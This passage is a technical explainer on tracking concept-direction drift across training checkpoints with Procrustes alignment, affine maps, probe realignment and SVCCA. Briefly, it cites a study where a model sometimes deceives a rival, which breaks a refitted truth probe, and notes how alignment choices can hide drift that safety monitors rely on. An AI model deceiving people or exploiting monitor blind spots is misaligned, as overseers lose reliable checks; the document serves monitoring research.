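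Using the final checkpoint's Σ_U throughout removes this source of drift, but it measures early directions with a matrix that the early model didn't have. Another option is to compute each direction's logit changes with its own checkpoint's output matrix, then correlate the logit changes. The vocabulary is the same at both checkpoints, so rotating the activations and the output matrix together would not affect the result. Both options work best at the last layer, because later layers transform a direction from the middle of the model before it reaches the output matrix.

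## What does Procrustes alignment remove, and what can it hide?

Procrustes alignment removes the rotation or reflection that all concept directions share between two checkpoints, so any remaining drift should be specific to the concept. It estimates this transformation from the activations at both checkpoints, and errors in the fit can make a direction look more or less stable than it is.

The method takes five steps:

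1. Run the same n texts through both checkpoints, and subtract each checkpoint's mean activation from its own matrix, X_s or X_t.
2. Compute the d × d matrix M = X_sᵀX_t. The entry in row i and column j is large if coordinate i at checkpoint s rises and falls with coordinate j at checkpoint t.
3. Take the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ. U and V are orthogonal matrices (rotations or reflections), and Σ is diagonal, with singular values σ₁, σ₂, … that are never negative.
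4. Set R = UVᵀ.
5. Carry the old direction over as Rᵀv_s and take its cosine with v_t to get the aligned cosine.

*Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same fit to compare networks trained on aerodynamic data and reports the leftover error as ‖X_sR − X_t‖ / ‖X_t‖. An error of 0 means a rotation accounts for the whole difference between the two sets of activations.

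For example, four activations at checkpoint s might be (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If training rotates the space by 90 degrees, they become (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) at checkpoint t. M then has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), and its singular values are 8 and 2. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives R, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the same 90-degree rotation. A concept direction of (1, 0) becomes (0, 1).

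### Why this is the best rotation

The aim is to make the squared error ‖X_sR − X_t‖² as small as possible. Expanding it gives

‖X_s‖² + ‖X_t‖² − 2 tr(RᵀM)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. R doesn't change any lengths, so only the last term depends on it, and the best R is the one that makes tr(RᵀM) largest. Substituting M = UΣVᵀ and reordering the product gives

tr(RᵀM) = tr(QΣ) = Σ σₖ qₖₖ, with Q = VᵀRᵀU

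Q is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore at most σ₁ + σ₂ + …, and it reaches that maximum when Q is the identity matrix, that is, when R = UVᵀ. *Reparameterizing Your Object Detectors for Weight Space Programming* (2026) gives the same proof.

The singular values also measure how strongly the data support each part of the rotation. In the example they are 8 and 2, but R weights both parts equally. This is a problem when some singular values are close to zero, because the data barely support the corresponding parts of R.

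### Words that seem to change meaning

Peter Schönemann solved this problem in a 1964 thesis. It is named after Procrustes, a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to fit them to a bed, although a rotation preserves lengths.

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, used Procrustes alignment to study how words change meaning. They trained a separate set of word vectors for each decade, in six collections of text covering four languages. Each training run can end up in a different rotation, so they aligned each decade with the next and measured a word's change as the cosine distance between its aligned vectors. With their best embedding method, seven of the ten English words that moved most between the 1900s and the 1990s had really changed meaning, in their judgment. "Headed" went from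 describing the top of a body to describing a direction of travel. Others were artefacts, such as "romance", which moved because the scanned novels sometimes included advertisements.

This became the standard approach. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) describes it as still predominant five years later, and *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026) applies it to several centuries of Sinhala. The approach assumes that most words kept their meaning, so a word that fails to align has probably changed meaning. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) states this assumption explicitly for a related method. For checkpoints, the equivalent assumption is that most of the variation in the activations has only rotated.

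In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested how much of the measured change was real. They shuffled the texts between decades, so that no word could have changed meaning from one "decade" to the next, and the measured change was still clearly above zero. Hamilton and colleagues had proposed as a law of language that rare words change more than common ones, but the correlation between frequency and change was nearly the same in the shuffled texts (−0.747) as in the real ones (−0.748). Dubossarsky and colleagues attributed this mainly to a compression step that distorts rare words more than common ones, rather than to the alignment.

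*Time-Out* (Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues, 2019) later isolated the effect of alignment by labelling each target word with its decade and training all the decades together in one space, which makes alignment unnecessary. The change measured in real texts exceeded the change measured in shuffled ones by 0.059 without alignment and by 0.033 with it. Pooling the decades also gives each vector more data, which could explain some of the improvement. But for a second type of word vector, which never needs a fitted rotation, pooling raised the difference between real and shuffled texts only from 0.028 to 0.033. Alignment therefore seems to cause most of the drop from 0.059 to 0.033, assuming that pooling helps both types about equally.

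Aligned distances are still useful despite this noise. In *A Wind of Change* (2019), their average correlation with human ratings of how much words had changed was 0.723, compared with 0.620 for a method based on each word's neighbours. But an aligned distance above zero is not by itself evidence of change. For concept directions, a good control would be to compare two checkpoints saved a few steps apart. The concept can hardly have moved between them, so any drift measured after alignment is mostly error.

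### How large are the rotations in Pythia?

Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, fitted these rotations to language models in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. He measures the size of a rotation R by ‖R − I‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of R − I, where I is the identity matrix. This is 0 if nothing rotates and about √(2d) for a random d × d rotation.

McCann first compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models that differ in their random starting weights. With d = 512, a random rotation should have a size of about 32.0. Across 56 combinations of model pair and position in the network, the average was 31.99, and the middle 80% lay between 31.94 and 32.03. The eigenvalues of R also matched those of random rotations. That match isn't conclusive, because a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along also has evenly spread eigenvalues. But McCann also found that the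 closest reordering of the coordinates was still 29.6 away from R, about what one would expect for a random matrix. These results fit the earlier argument that separate random starts leave models in unrelated rotations.

In McCann's functional test, a sparse autoencoder trained on one model had an explained variance between −2.11 and 0.75 on the others before alignment, and between 0.85 and 0.99 after.

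The same study compares checkpoints within a run. In the earlier Pythia example, which used steps 3,000 and 143,000, alignment raised explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73. The activations came from layer 3 of one model, the rotation had a size of 16.81, and the dictionary explained 0.907 of the variance at its own checkpoint. McCann also trained a two-layer model with 104,000 parameters and d = 64 to match brackets, and compared steps 30,000 and 58,000 at seven positions.

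| Comparison in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* | ‖R − I‖ | Size of a random rotation | Explained variance, unaligned | Explained variance, aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m, different seeds | 31.99 on average | 32.0 | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-70m, steps 3,000 and 143,000 | 16.81 | 32.0 | −0.86 | 0.73 |
| Bracket model, different seeds | 10.80 to 11.25 | 11.3 | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
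| Bracket model, steps 30,000 and 58,000 | 2.9 to 10.4 | 11.3 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.999 |

The Pythia checkpoints differ by more than a rotation. Even after alignment, the dictionary leaves 27% of the variance unexplained at the other checkpoint, compared with 9.3% at its own. Part of this increase could come from a change in activation norm, which a rotation can't undo.

Explained variance is also a lenient test of whether individual features line up. In the bracket model, McCann replaced the activations with random noise that had the same mean and covariance, and the dictionary still explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance. A high score after alignment could mean only that the activations' mean and covariance match. McCann also checked whether each feature was active on the same tokens in two Pythia models. Alignment raised the average correlation from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and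 0.44, but many features still responded quite differently. McCann doesn't report this test for checkpoints of a single run.

McCann took difference-in-means steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one Pythia model and added them to others without rotating them. They disturbed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the original model. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first, but a forum post about the study, *Features of SAEs are universal*, still lists the benefit of doing so as a prediction, so the study doesn't show that alignment makes steering vectors work across models.

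### What does a rotation of 16.81 mean?

The size of a rotation becomes easier to interpret as an average cosine. R and I each have a squared size of d, so

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R

For a unit vector u, the cosine between u and its rotated image is uᵀRu. Averaged over all directions, this is tr R / d, which means

average cosine = 1 − ‖R − I‖² / 2d

For Pythia, this is 1 − 16.81²/1,024, or about 0.72, the cosine of a 44-degree angle. For rotations between separately trained models, it is almost exactly zero.

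Volume in the rotation group isn't proportional to distance, so the sizes 16.81 and 32.0 don't support McCann's conclusion that drift within a run covers about 50% of the volume that differences between seeds cover. For random rotations in 512 dimensions, tr R has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so nearly all of them have a size between 31.9 and 32.1. A size of 16.81 requires a trace of about 371, which is 371 standard deviations above the mean. The within-run rotation is large, but rotations that close to the identity make up practically none of the group's volume.

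The average also hides how the rotation is distributed across directions. The size would be about 16.8 if every direction had turned by 44 degrees, but also if 371 dimensions had stayed fixed while the other 141 rotated at random. In the second case, the cosine between a concept direction before and after the rotation would be 1 if the direction lay within the 371 fixed dimensions, and about 0 if it lay within the other 141. To measure how far the common rotation turned "evil", one has to compute the cosine between v_s and Rᵀv_s for that concept.

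McCann calls the checkpoint comparison the most dubious part of the experiment because it covers one pair of checkpoints at one layer of one model. But the drop to −0.86 without alignment would be hard to explain if the activations had barely changed.

### Too few texts

R has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, or about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. With 400 texts and one activation from each, the centered activations span at most 399 dimensions, so the data don't determine how R rotates the other 3,697. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) makes this point about fits of this kind, although the arbitrary part of the rotation had almost no effect on the results in its experiments.

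A random rotation in the 3,697 free dimensions can greatly increase ‖R − I‖ and lower aligned cosines. If the two checkpoints are identical but the software fills in those dimensions with a random rotation, ‖R − I‖ is √(2 × 3,697), or about 86, close to the 90.5 of a fully random rotation. If half the squared length of v_s lies outside the 399 dimensions, the alignment rotates that part arbitrarily, and the aligned cosine is about 0.5 even though the direction never moved.

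Inside the 399 dimensions, the error instead makes activations look more similar than they are. A few hundred random activations in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so a rotation can carry any such set almost exactly onto another, even if the two have nothing in common. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, describe this as overfitting the rotation and prove that the error can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many samples.

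Their worst case gives a useful rule of thumb. If two sets of activations are unrelated, all dimensions have equal variance and n is much larger than d, the average similarity after alignment is about

0.85 √(d/n)

on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With d = 4,096 and n = 100,000, unrelated activations still reach 0.17. Real activations have most of their variance in fewer dimensions, which makes the problem smaller, but tokens from the same text are not independent samples, which makes it larger.

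McCann's Pythia fits used 65,536 tokens for 512 dimensions, so this kind of overfitting should be modest there, even though McCann seems to have fitted and scored each rotation on the same batch. Studies with a few hundred prompts are at greater risk of it. In *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (2026), which matches images to captions in 384 dimensions, Procrustes did worse than a method that fits no rotation when there were 100 or fewer paired examples. With 500, Procrustes ranked the right caption first 55.5% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the other method.

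### Weak directions

More data doesn't fully solve the problem, because some directions barely vary in any text. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) warns that a Procrustes fit becomes unstable when singular values are close to zero. Suppose nothing has rotated and M has diagonal entries of 8 and 0.1 and zeros elsewhere, so R is the identity. If a little noise changes the 0.1 to −0.1, R flips the second axis, and ‖R − I‖ rises from 0 to 2. The fit hardly changes, because almost no activation has any length along that axis.

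Squared error weights each direction according to its variance, but ‖R − I‖ weights all directions equally, so noise in low-variance directions inflates the measured rotation. This probably explains why the rotation between checkpoints of the bracket model was largest at the input embedding (10.4) and fell steadily to about 3 in the last layers. McCann concludes from this pattern that drift is concentrated at the input. But the model has only nine meaningful tokens and a six-dimensional position code, so its input activations can vary in at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. A random rotation of the other 49 would make ‖R − I‖ about √98, or 9.9, even if the embedding had not moved. The dictionary also explained at least 0.90 of the variance at the input without alignment, which would be odd after a nearly random rotation.

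One solution is to weight the average cosine by variance:

tr(RΣ_s) / tr(Σ_s)

where Σ_s is the covariance of the activations at checkpoint s. Directions in which the activations don't vary then count for nothing. Outlier dimensions can dominate this number, so it should be computed with and without them.

Another solution is to prefer small rotations unless the data clearly support a large one. Andreella and Finos (2020), in *Procrustes analysis for high-dimensional data*, did this for brain scans, which can have 200,000 dimensions and only about 200 time points. They put a prior on R that can be centered on no rotation, which amounts to adding a multiple of the identity, kI, to M before taking the singular value decomposition. In the example above, k = 1 changes the entries 8 and −0.1 to 9 and 0.9, and R is the identity again. The prior makes sense for checkpoints of a single run, which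 share a starting point, but not for separately trained models. It will underestimate any real rotation of weak directions, and the result depends on k, so the aligned cosine should be reported for several values of k.

### Fitting the rotation to the concept itself

The most serious way to hide drift is to fit R on the same examples that define the concept. In a set of harmful and harmless prompts, the difference between the two classes may be the largest source of variation. Turning v_s toward v_t then reduces the alignment error most, whether or not other directions turned between the checkpoints.

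Suppose "evil" moves from the first axis to the second, a turn of 90 degrees, while all other variation along these axes stays where it was. The other variation adds w to each diagonal entry of M, and "evil" adds K to the entry that links the old axis to the new one. The best rotation gives an aligned cosine of

K / √(K² + 4w²)

When the concept dominates the examples (K = 10w), the aligned cosine is 0.98, so alignment hides almost all of the drift. When the concept is rare (K = w/10), the aligned cosine is 0.05, which is close to the true value. The raw cosine is 0 in both cases.

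R should therefore come from neutral text, such as ordinary web pages, with far more tokens than dimensions. But if neutral text hardly varies along "evil", the rotation of that direction is poorly determined, and the aligned cosine may come out too low. Fitting R separately on two halves of the neutral text and comparing the two versions of Rᵀv_s tests for this. If they disagree, the text needs more variety, for example stories about crime and conflict that nobody has sorted into evil and harmless.

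Fitting and scoring on different texts also guards against overfitting. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) tested this on artificial data with a known correlation between two 64-dimensional representations. With 50,000 points for fitting and a separate set for scoring, Procrustes recovered the true correlation with an average error of −0.004. But this fit used almost 800 points per dimension, and the same ratio at d = 4,096 would require about 3.2 million points.

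Randomly reordering the rows of X_t, then refitting R and recomputing the score, shows how much similarity the fit can produce by chance. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) did this for two models that predict protein structures, using a rotation fitted to whitened activations. The fraction of variance explained in new data was about 0.9 with the correct pairs and about −1 with shuffled pairs. Unrelated activations of equal size should score −1, because the error then contains the variance of both sets.

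If R must be fitted on labelled examples, shuffling the texts within each class is more informative. This breaks the pairing between individual texts but preserves the difference between the classes. If the aligned cosine stays at 0.95 after the shuffle, it depends little on the pairing, and R may simply have mapped one checkpoint's class difference onto the other's.

Any report of an aligned cosine should also give the raw cosine, the shuffled baseline, and the number of tokens used to fit R. If "evil" has a raw cosine of 0.3 and an aligned cosine of 0.9, with R fitted on neutral text and a shuffled baseline near zero, a shared rotation probably explains most of the drift. The same two cosines would be much weaker evidence for this if R had been fitted on 200 evil and harmless stories.

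## When is a rotation not enough, and what does an affine map add?

A rotation preserves every length and angle, so it can't undo a change that stretches some dimensions more than others, or one that pushes "evil" toward "impolite". An affine map can undo both. It predicts each activation at checkpoint t from the same token's activation at checkpoint s:

h_t ≈ A h_s + b

Here h_s and h_t are columns of d numbers, A can be any d × d matrix, and b is a constant vector that accounts for a shift in the mean. Procrustes alignment restricts A to rotations and reflections. That restriction was probably too strict for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, whose checkpoints still differed noticeably after the best rotation.

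### Fitting the map

With centered activation matrices X_s and X_t and mean activations μ_s and μ_t, the least-squares solution is

Aᵀ = (X_sᵀX_s)⁻¹ X_sᵀX_t and b = μ_t − Aμ_s

This amounts to d ordinary regressions, one for each coordinate at checkpoint t. Procrustes uses the same matrix X_sᵀX_t but sets its singular values to 1, which discards information about stretching.

Regression overfits when there are few samples, so researchers often add a penalty α on large entries of A, as *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does. This method, ridge regression, replaces X_sᵀX_s with X_sᵀX_s + αI before inverting. The penalty pulls A toward zero, most strongly along dimensions with little variance, which can look like drift. Suppose the two checkpoints are identical, and the squared activations add up to 100 along one dimension and 1 along another. With α = 1,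 ridge regression multiplies these dimensions by 0.99 and 0.5. A concept direction of (1, 1) becomes (0.99, 0.5) and appears to turn by 18 degrees.

For checkpoints of one run, it makes more sense to pull A toward the identity matrix:

Aᵀ = (X_sᵀX_s + αI)⁻¹ (X_sᵀX_t + αI)

Identical checkpoints then give exactly A = I.

A low-rank map is a compromise between a rotation and a full affine map. It has the form A = Q + UVᵀ, where Q is a rotation and U and V are d × k matrices. The correction UVᵀ takes the activation's dot products with the k columns of V and uses them to weight the k columns of U. With d = 4,096 and k = 64, it adds about 520,000 free parameters to the rotation's 8.4 million, while a full A has 16.8 million. One way to fit the map is to find Q by Procrustes, regress the remaining error on h_s, and keep the k largest components of the predicted error. The smallest k that gives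 a good fit then measures how many directions changed in ways that a rotation can't capture.

### Difference vectors and probe weights transform differently

A difference in means is a difference between two average activations, so A carries it over directly and b cancels:

v_t = A v_s

Probe weights are different because they turn an activation into a score. To give the same score at checkpoint t, they have to undo the map:

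w_s · h_s = w_s · A⁻¹(h_t − b) = (A⁻ᵀw_s) · (h_t − b)

The new weights are therefore w_t = A⁻ᵀw_s, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) states the general rule that, under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, small displacements transform by the matrix of derivatives, and gradients transform by its inverse transpose. Probe weights transform like gradients because they are the gradient of the probe's score.

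The map A = diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate. A difference in means of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while probe weights of (1, 1) become (0.5, 1). The activation (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), and its probe score stays at 1 with the new weights. If we carried the weights over with A by mistake, we would get (2, 1) and a score of 4. The cosine between the correct and incorrect weights is 0.8, so the mistake alone would look like 37 degrees of drift.

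The two rules give the same direction for every vector only if A is a rotation or reflection, with or without uniform scaling. Code written for Procrustes can therefore treat both kinds of vector alike, but it will give wrong answers for probes if someone replaces the rotation with an affine map.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, apply both rules to sparse autoencoders. Each autoencoder feature has one direction that detects it in an activation and another that writes it into the reconstruction. To move a feature from model A to model B, they transform the writing direction with the map from A to B, and the detecting direction with the transposed map from B to A. They fit both maps with a penalty that encourages each to undo the other.

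Fitting the backward map is also safer than inverting A when checkpoints are noisy. Suppose a coordinate has the same variance at both checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Regression gives a slope of 0.5 in both directions, but inverting the forward slope gives 2. Inverting would therefore give that coordinate four times the weight in the probe that the backward map does, even though it is poorly predicted.

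The probe's constant also has to change. If the old score was w_s · h_s + c_s, the new constant is c_s − w_t · b. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* makes the equivalent correction when it moves a whole classifier between networks. Without this correction, the ranking of the prompts stays the same but the threshold is wrong, as in Shire and Kim's false alarms.

The distinction also matters for steering. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls adding probe weights to an activation a "type mismatch", because the weights act on activations and aren't activations themselves. In one of the paper's examples, steering Gemma-3-4B this way toward third-person verbs also made unrelated words such as "to" more likely. A probe from an early checkpoint may therefore steer a later one badly even if the probe hasn't drifted.

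### Restoring a probe without labels

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto studied how quickly probes go out of date during training. The models appear to be small transformers with 8 layers and d = 256, trained on short stories made from a template. Each story mentions a character, a place and an object, such as Mia, a forest and a compass, and the probes' task is to read these from a single activation halfway through the network.

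Probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps with all three random seeds, and probes also failed on all six pairings of separately trained models. The affine map repaired the probes in all nine cases and needed about 7,000 pairs of activations.

The nine cases seem to be the three within-run comparisons plus the six pairings, so only three concern drift during training. Those three are still good evidence that the information survived. The map was fitted to 27 pairs of activations per dimension, without labels, so it couldn't have learned the concept of a forest or a compass.

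Dingeto also tried simpler maps on one within-run case and two pairings of separate models. A rotation recovered about half of what the probes had lost. Maps of rank 1 and 4 recovered almost nothing, but maps of rank 16 to 64 recovered nearly everything. Dingeto concludes that full recovery needs a "non-orthogonal change" of about that rank.

A rotation alone wasn't enough, which is fairly good evidence of a non-orthogonal change, but the rank is harder to interpret. The maps of rank 1 and 4 did worse than the rotation alone. Adding a correction to a rotation shouldn't make it much worse, so these were probably complete maps rather than corrections. A complete map of rank 4 keeps only four dimensions of the activation, which would ruin these probes even if the checkpoints were identical. Telling apart the stories' 20 names, 12 places and 12 objects can take up to 19 + 11 + 11 = 41 dimensions,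 which is within the range Dingeto found. The rank may therefore reflect how many dimensions the probes needed. Fitting Q + UVᵀ, a rotation plus a correction of rank k, with increasing k would show how much of the change was not a rotation.

Duan, whose work Dingeto cites as independent support, found much the same in two larger models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after fine-tuning. Across 216 combinations of model, probe, layer and update, 105 probes still worked well enough, and a map fitted without labels repaired the other 111.

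A repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it back above 0.70 to count, but the typical repair did much better. Probes for personal information lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the repairs depended on pairing each text with itself.

### Frozen, realigned and refitted probes

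These experiments use three kinds of probe at the later checkpoint.

| Probe | Weights at checkpoint t | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | w_s | Nothing new |
| Realigned | A⁻ᵀw_s, with a corrected constant | The same unlabelled texts run through both checkpoints |
| Refitted | New weights | Labelled examples at checkpoint t |

To realign, Duan maps the new activations back to the old checkpoint and leaves the probe unchanged, which has the same effect as changing the probe's weights.

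If the frozen probe fails but the realigned one works, the information is still there but the model encodes it differently. If only the refitted probe works, the map may be poor, the change may not be linear, or the refitted probe may rely on a different cue. If all three fail, the information is probably no longer linearly readable, provided there were enough labelled examples to fit a good probe.

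In Dingeto's study, extra training objectives had made 64 chosen words easy to read from the activations of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. When training continued without those objectives, the AUROC of refitted probes for one group of these words fell from 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps, and to 0.79 by step 2,000. Frozen probes would have failed too, but realigning them couldn't have helped much, because these words had become harder to read even with refitted probes.

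Many studies report results only for frozen and refitted probes. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tracked both kinds while a model was trained to write code with reinforcement learning. Each of their prompts pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text, and ends with a question about one name's task. A probe predicts the answer from the activation at the last token. Accuracy started at 0.864 and fell to 0.714 for a probe frozen at the base model and to 0.792 for a refitted probe.

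Ravulapalli and Chadha say that their comparison doesn't allow the frozen probe's loss of 0.150 to be divided into 0.072 of lost information and 0.078 of rotation. The refitted probe learns from a limited number of examples, so it can get worse just because other things in the activations have become noisier. It can also hide a loss. If training erased the old cue and created a new one, the frozen probe would fail and the refitted one would do well, as if the space had rotated. The gap of 0.078 could also come from stretching, shearing or a shifted mean as easily as from a rotation.

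A realigned probe would help separate these explanations. If a rotation fitted on unlabelled text raised the frozen probe from 0.714 to about 0.79, a rotation would be enough to explain the gap. If only an affine map closed the gap, the change must have included stretching, shearing or a shift in the mean. The refitted probe's decline is also uncertain, because they found no detectable trend in refitted accuracy in another test on code-trained checkpoints.

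Refitting can also make a probe much worse. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares truth probes across prompts instead of checkpoints. The training examples involved an ally, and the test examples involved a rival, whom the model sometimes deceives. For one prompt, the frozen and refitted probes both scored 1.000 on held-out ally examples, but on the same rival examples the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. The refitted probe was almost always wrong on the rival examples, probably because it had learned something that matches the truth only when the model is honest.

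Freezing isn't always better, though. On another task in the same study, frozen directions fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

### Early probes that kept working

Some probes stay accurate for much longer. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a checkpoint would answer a given question correctly. A probe from step 200,000 of OLMo-3-7B, about 14% of the way through pretraining, had an average AUROC of 0.764 at its own checkpoint and 0.751 at the last one. A probe trained shortly before the end scored 0.778 at the last checkpoint, less than 0.03 higher than the old probe. In Apertus-8B, an early probe fell from 0.781 to 0.743.

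This doesn't show that any concept direction stayed still. The probe is a small transformer that reads every layer of the model, and a linear probe scored only 0.581 even at the checkpoint it was trained on. The small transformer could also be learning which questions are hard, which changes little during training. Some evidence for this is that when Liu and colleagues added noise to a checkpoint's weights, the checkpoint's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46.

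The position in the prompt where a probe reads activations may also matter. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how post-training changes a model's judgment of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Swapping activations between checkpoints in two models showed that, from the middle layers on, activations at positions after the text carried the change, while those at positions in the text did not. This fits the suspicion that post-training changes activations most around the chat template, where Heidari and colleagues measured their directions.

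Linear truth probes also lost little performance after fine-tuning in one large model. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that present invented companies and people as real. It then used frozen truth probes to tell real things from fictional ones. In Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.82 or 0.83. In Qwen3-14B, it fell to 0.65 after fine-tuning the chat model directly, and to 0.75 after fine-tuning the base model and adding the resulting weight changes to the chat model.

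However, part of the fall in Qwen could be a change in what the model represents as true. After direct training, it gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. If the model now represents Harry Potter as a real person, a frozen probe that gives him a higher truth score is working correctly. Realigning the probe to restore its old scores would hide the change the researchers wanted to measure.

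### What the extra flexibility costs

With d = 4,096, the regression for each coordinate estimates 4,096 slopes. Even if the activations at two checkpoints are unrelated, a regression on n tokens explains about d/n of the variance in those tokens. For 10,000 tokens, that is 41%. On new tokens, the same map's explained variance would be about −69%, much worse than predicting the mean. With 100,000 tokens, the two figures are about 4% and −4%. Scoring the map on held-out text therefore matters even more than for Procrustes.

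Fitting the map on the examples that define the concept causes a worse problem, and adding more examples doesn't solve it. Suppose some linear function of the activations at checkpoint s gives exactly the right label for every example. The least-squares map then carries v_s exactly onto v_t, however far the concept moved. To see why, recall that v_s = X_sᵀc, where the column c depends only on the labels. Substituting the formula for A gives

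A v_s = X_tᵀHc, with H = X_s(X_sᵀX_s)⁻¹X_sᵀ

H replaces any column of numbers with its best linear prediction from X_s. Since X_s predicts the labels perfectly, Hc = c, and the result is X_tᵀc = v_t. Real labels are rarely this predictable, but the better a linear function fits them, the closer the aligned cosine is to 1.

Fitting Procrustes on plenty of neutral text largely avoids this problem, but an affine map fitted on the same text can still hide the movement of a single concept. Suppose "evil" starts at (1, 0) and "impolite" at (0, 1), and activations vary equally along both axes. Training moves "evil" to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves "impolite" where it was. The cosine between the two concepts rises from 0 to 0.8, which most people would call a real change in "evil".

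| Metric | "Evil" | "Impolite" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw cosine | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Aligned cosine after Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Aligned cosine after an affine map | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The affine map shears the space to put "evil" exactly in its new place, so the aligned cosine shows no drift. Procrustes can't shear, so it rotates everything by 27 degrees, which splits the movement evenly between the two concepts even though only one moved. An affine aligned cosine of 1 therefore shows that a linear map can recover the old direction from the new activations, but not that the direction stayed the same or kept its relations with other concepts.

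The map itself still records the change. Any invertible A can be written as QS, where Q is a rotation or reflection and S stretches or shrinks the space along perpendicular axes. If S scales every axis equally, training only rotated and rescaled the activations. In the example, S scales one axis by 1.34 and the other by 0.45, so the activations did more than rotate. Reporting these factors with the aligned cosine would show how much the map distorts the space to fit the activations, though factors along directions with little variance will mostly reflect noise.

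## What can SVCCA and CKA say about a single concept?

You can learn very little about a single concept from SVCCA or CKA. Each reduces the full activation matrices, X_s and X_t, to one number without using information about which inputs involve the concept. Both scores could stay close to 1 even if "evil" vanished from the model. Either score could also fall sharply without any change in the "evil" direction. But researchers often use these scores to compare checkpoints, so it helps to know what affects them. Some of the same calculations also work on sets of concept directions.

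### How SVCCA works

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, treat each coordinate of a layer as a list of n numbers, one for each input. Together, a layer's coordinates span a subspace of n-dimensional space, and SVCCA measures how well the subspaces at two checkpoints match:

1. Center each activation matrix, take its singular value decomposition, and keep the largest principal components, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance.
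2. Find the combination of components at checkpoint s and the combination at checkpoint t whose values correlate most strongly across the inputs. This correlation is ρ₁, the first canonical correlation.
3. Find the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continue until the smaller set of components runs out after m pairs.
4. Average the correlations: (ρ₁ + … + ρ_m) / m.

If the columns of Q_s and Q_t form orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_sᵀQ_t. Plain CCA omits the SVD reduction that SVCCA performs first.

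The first step matters because canonical correlations give a component that barely varies as much weight as the largest one, and Raghu and colleagues consider many of the small components to be noise. But the 99% rule can discard far too much in language models. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, for example, one direction accounts for so much of the variance that SVCCA would keep only that direction and discard nearly everything a concept could depend on.

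Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, looked at the individual correlations in image classifiers and small language models. Many of them kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. The 100 canonical directions that stabilized earliest stayed stable, while the 100 least stable kept drifting. They interpreted the unstable directions as noise and replaced the plain average with a weighted one, Σ αᵢρᵢ, where

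αᵢ ∝ Σⱼ |hᵢ · zⱼ|

Here hᵢ holds the values of the i-th canonical combination on the n inputs, scaled to length 1, and zⱼ holds the values of coordinate j. The weights add up to 1. This method, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to combinations that account for more of the layer's activity. The weights come from only one of the two checkpoints, so swapping the checkpoints can change the score.

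PWCCA's weighting can make drift in a single concept harder to detect. If "evil" accounts for little of the model's activity on ordinary text, PWCCA gives it little weight, even if a safety monitor depends on it.

### Early results on training

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare each layer of an image classifier during training with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input generally reached their final state first. This suggested that training could use less computation if those layers stopped updating partway through the run.

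Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, applied SVCCA to a language model with two recurrent layers, an older design than the transformer. They trained it on Wikipedia for 50 passes through the data. The first recurrent layer settled slightly after the second, the opposite of the earlier pattern. They suggest that their much larger training set may explain the difference.

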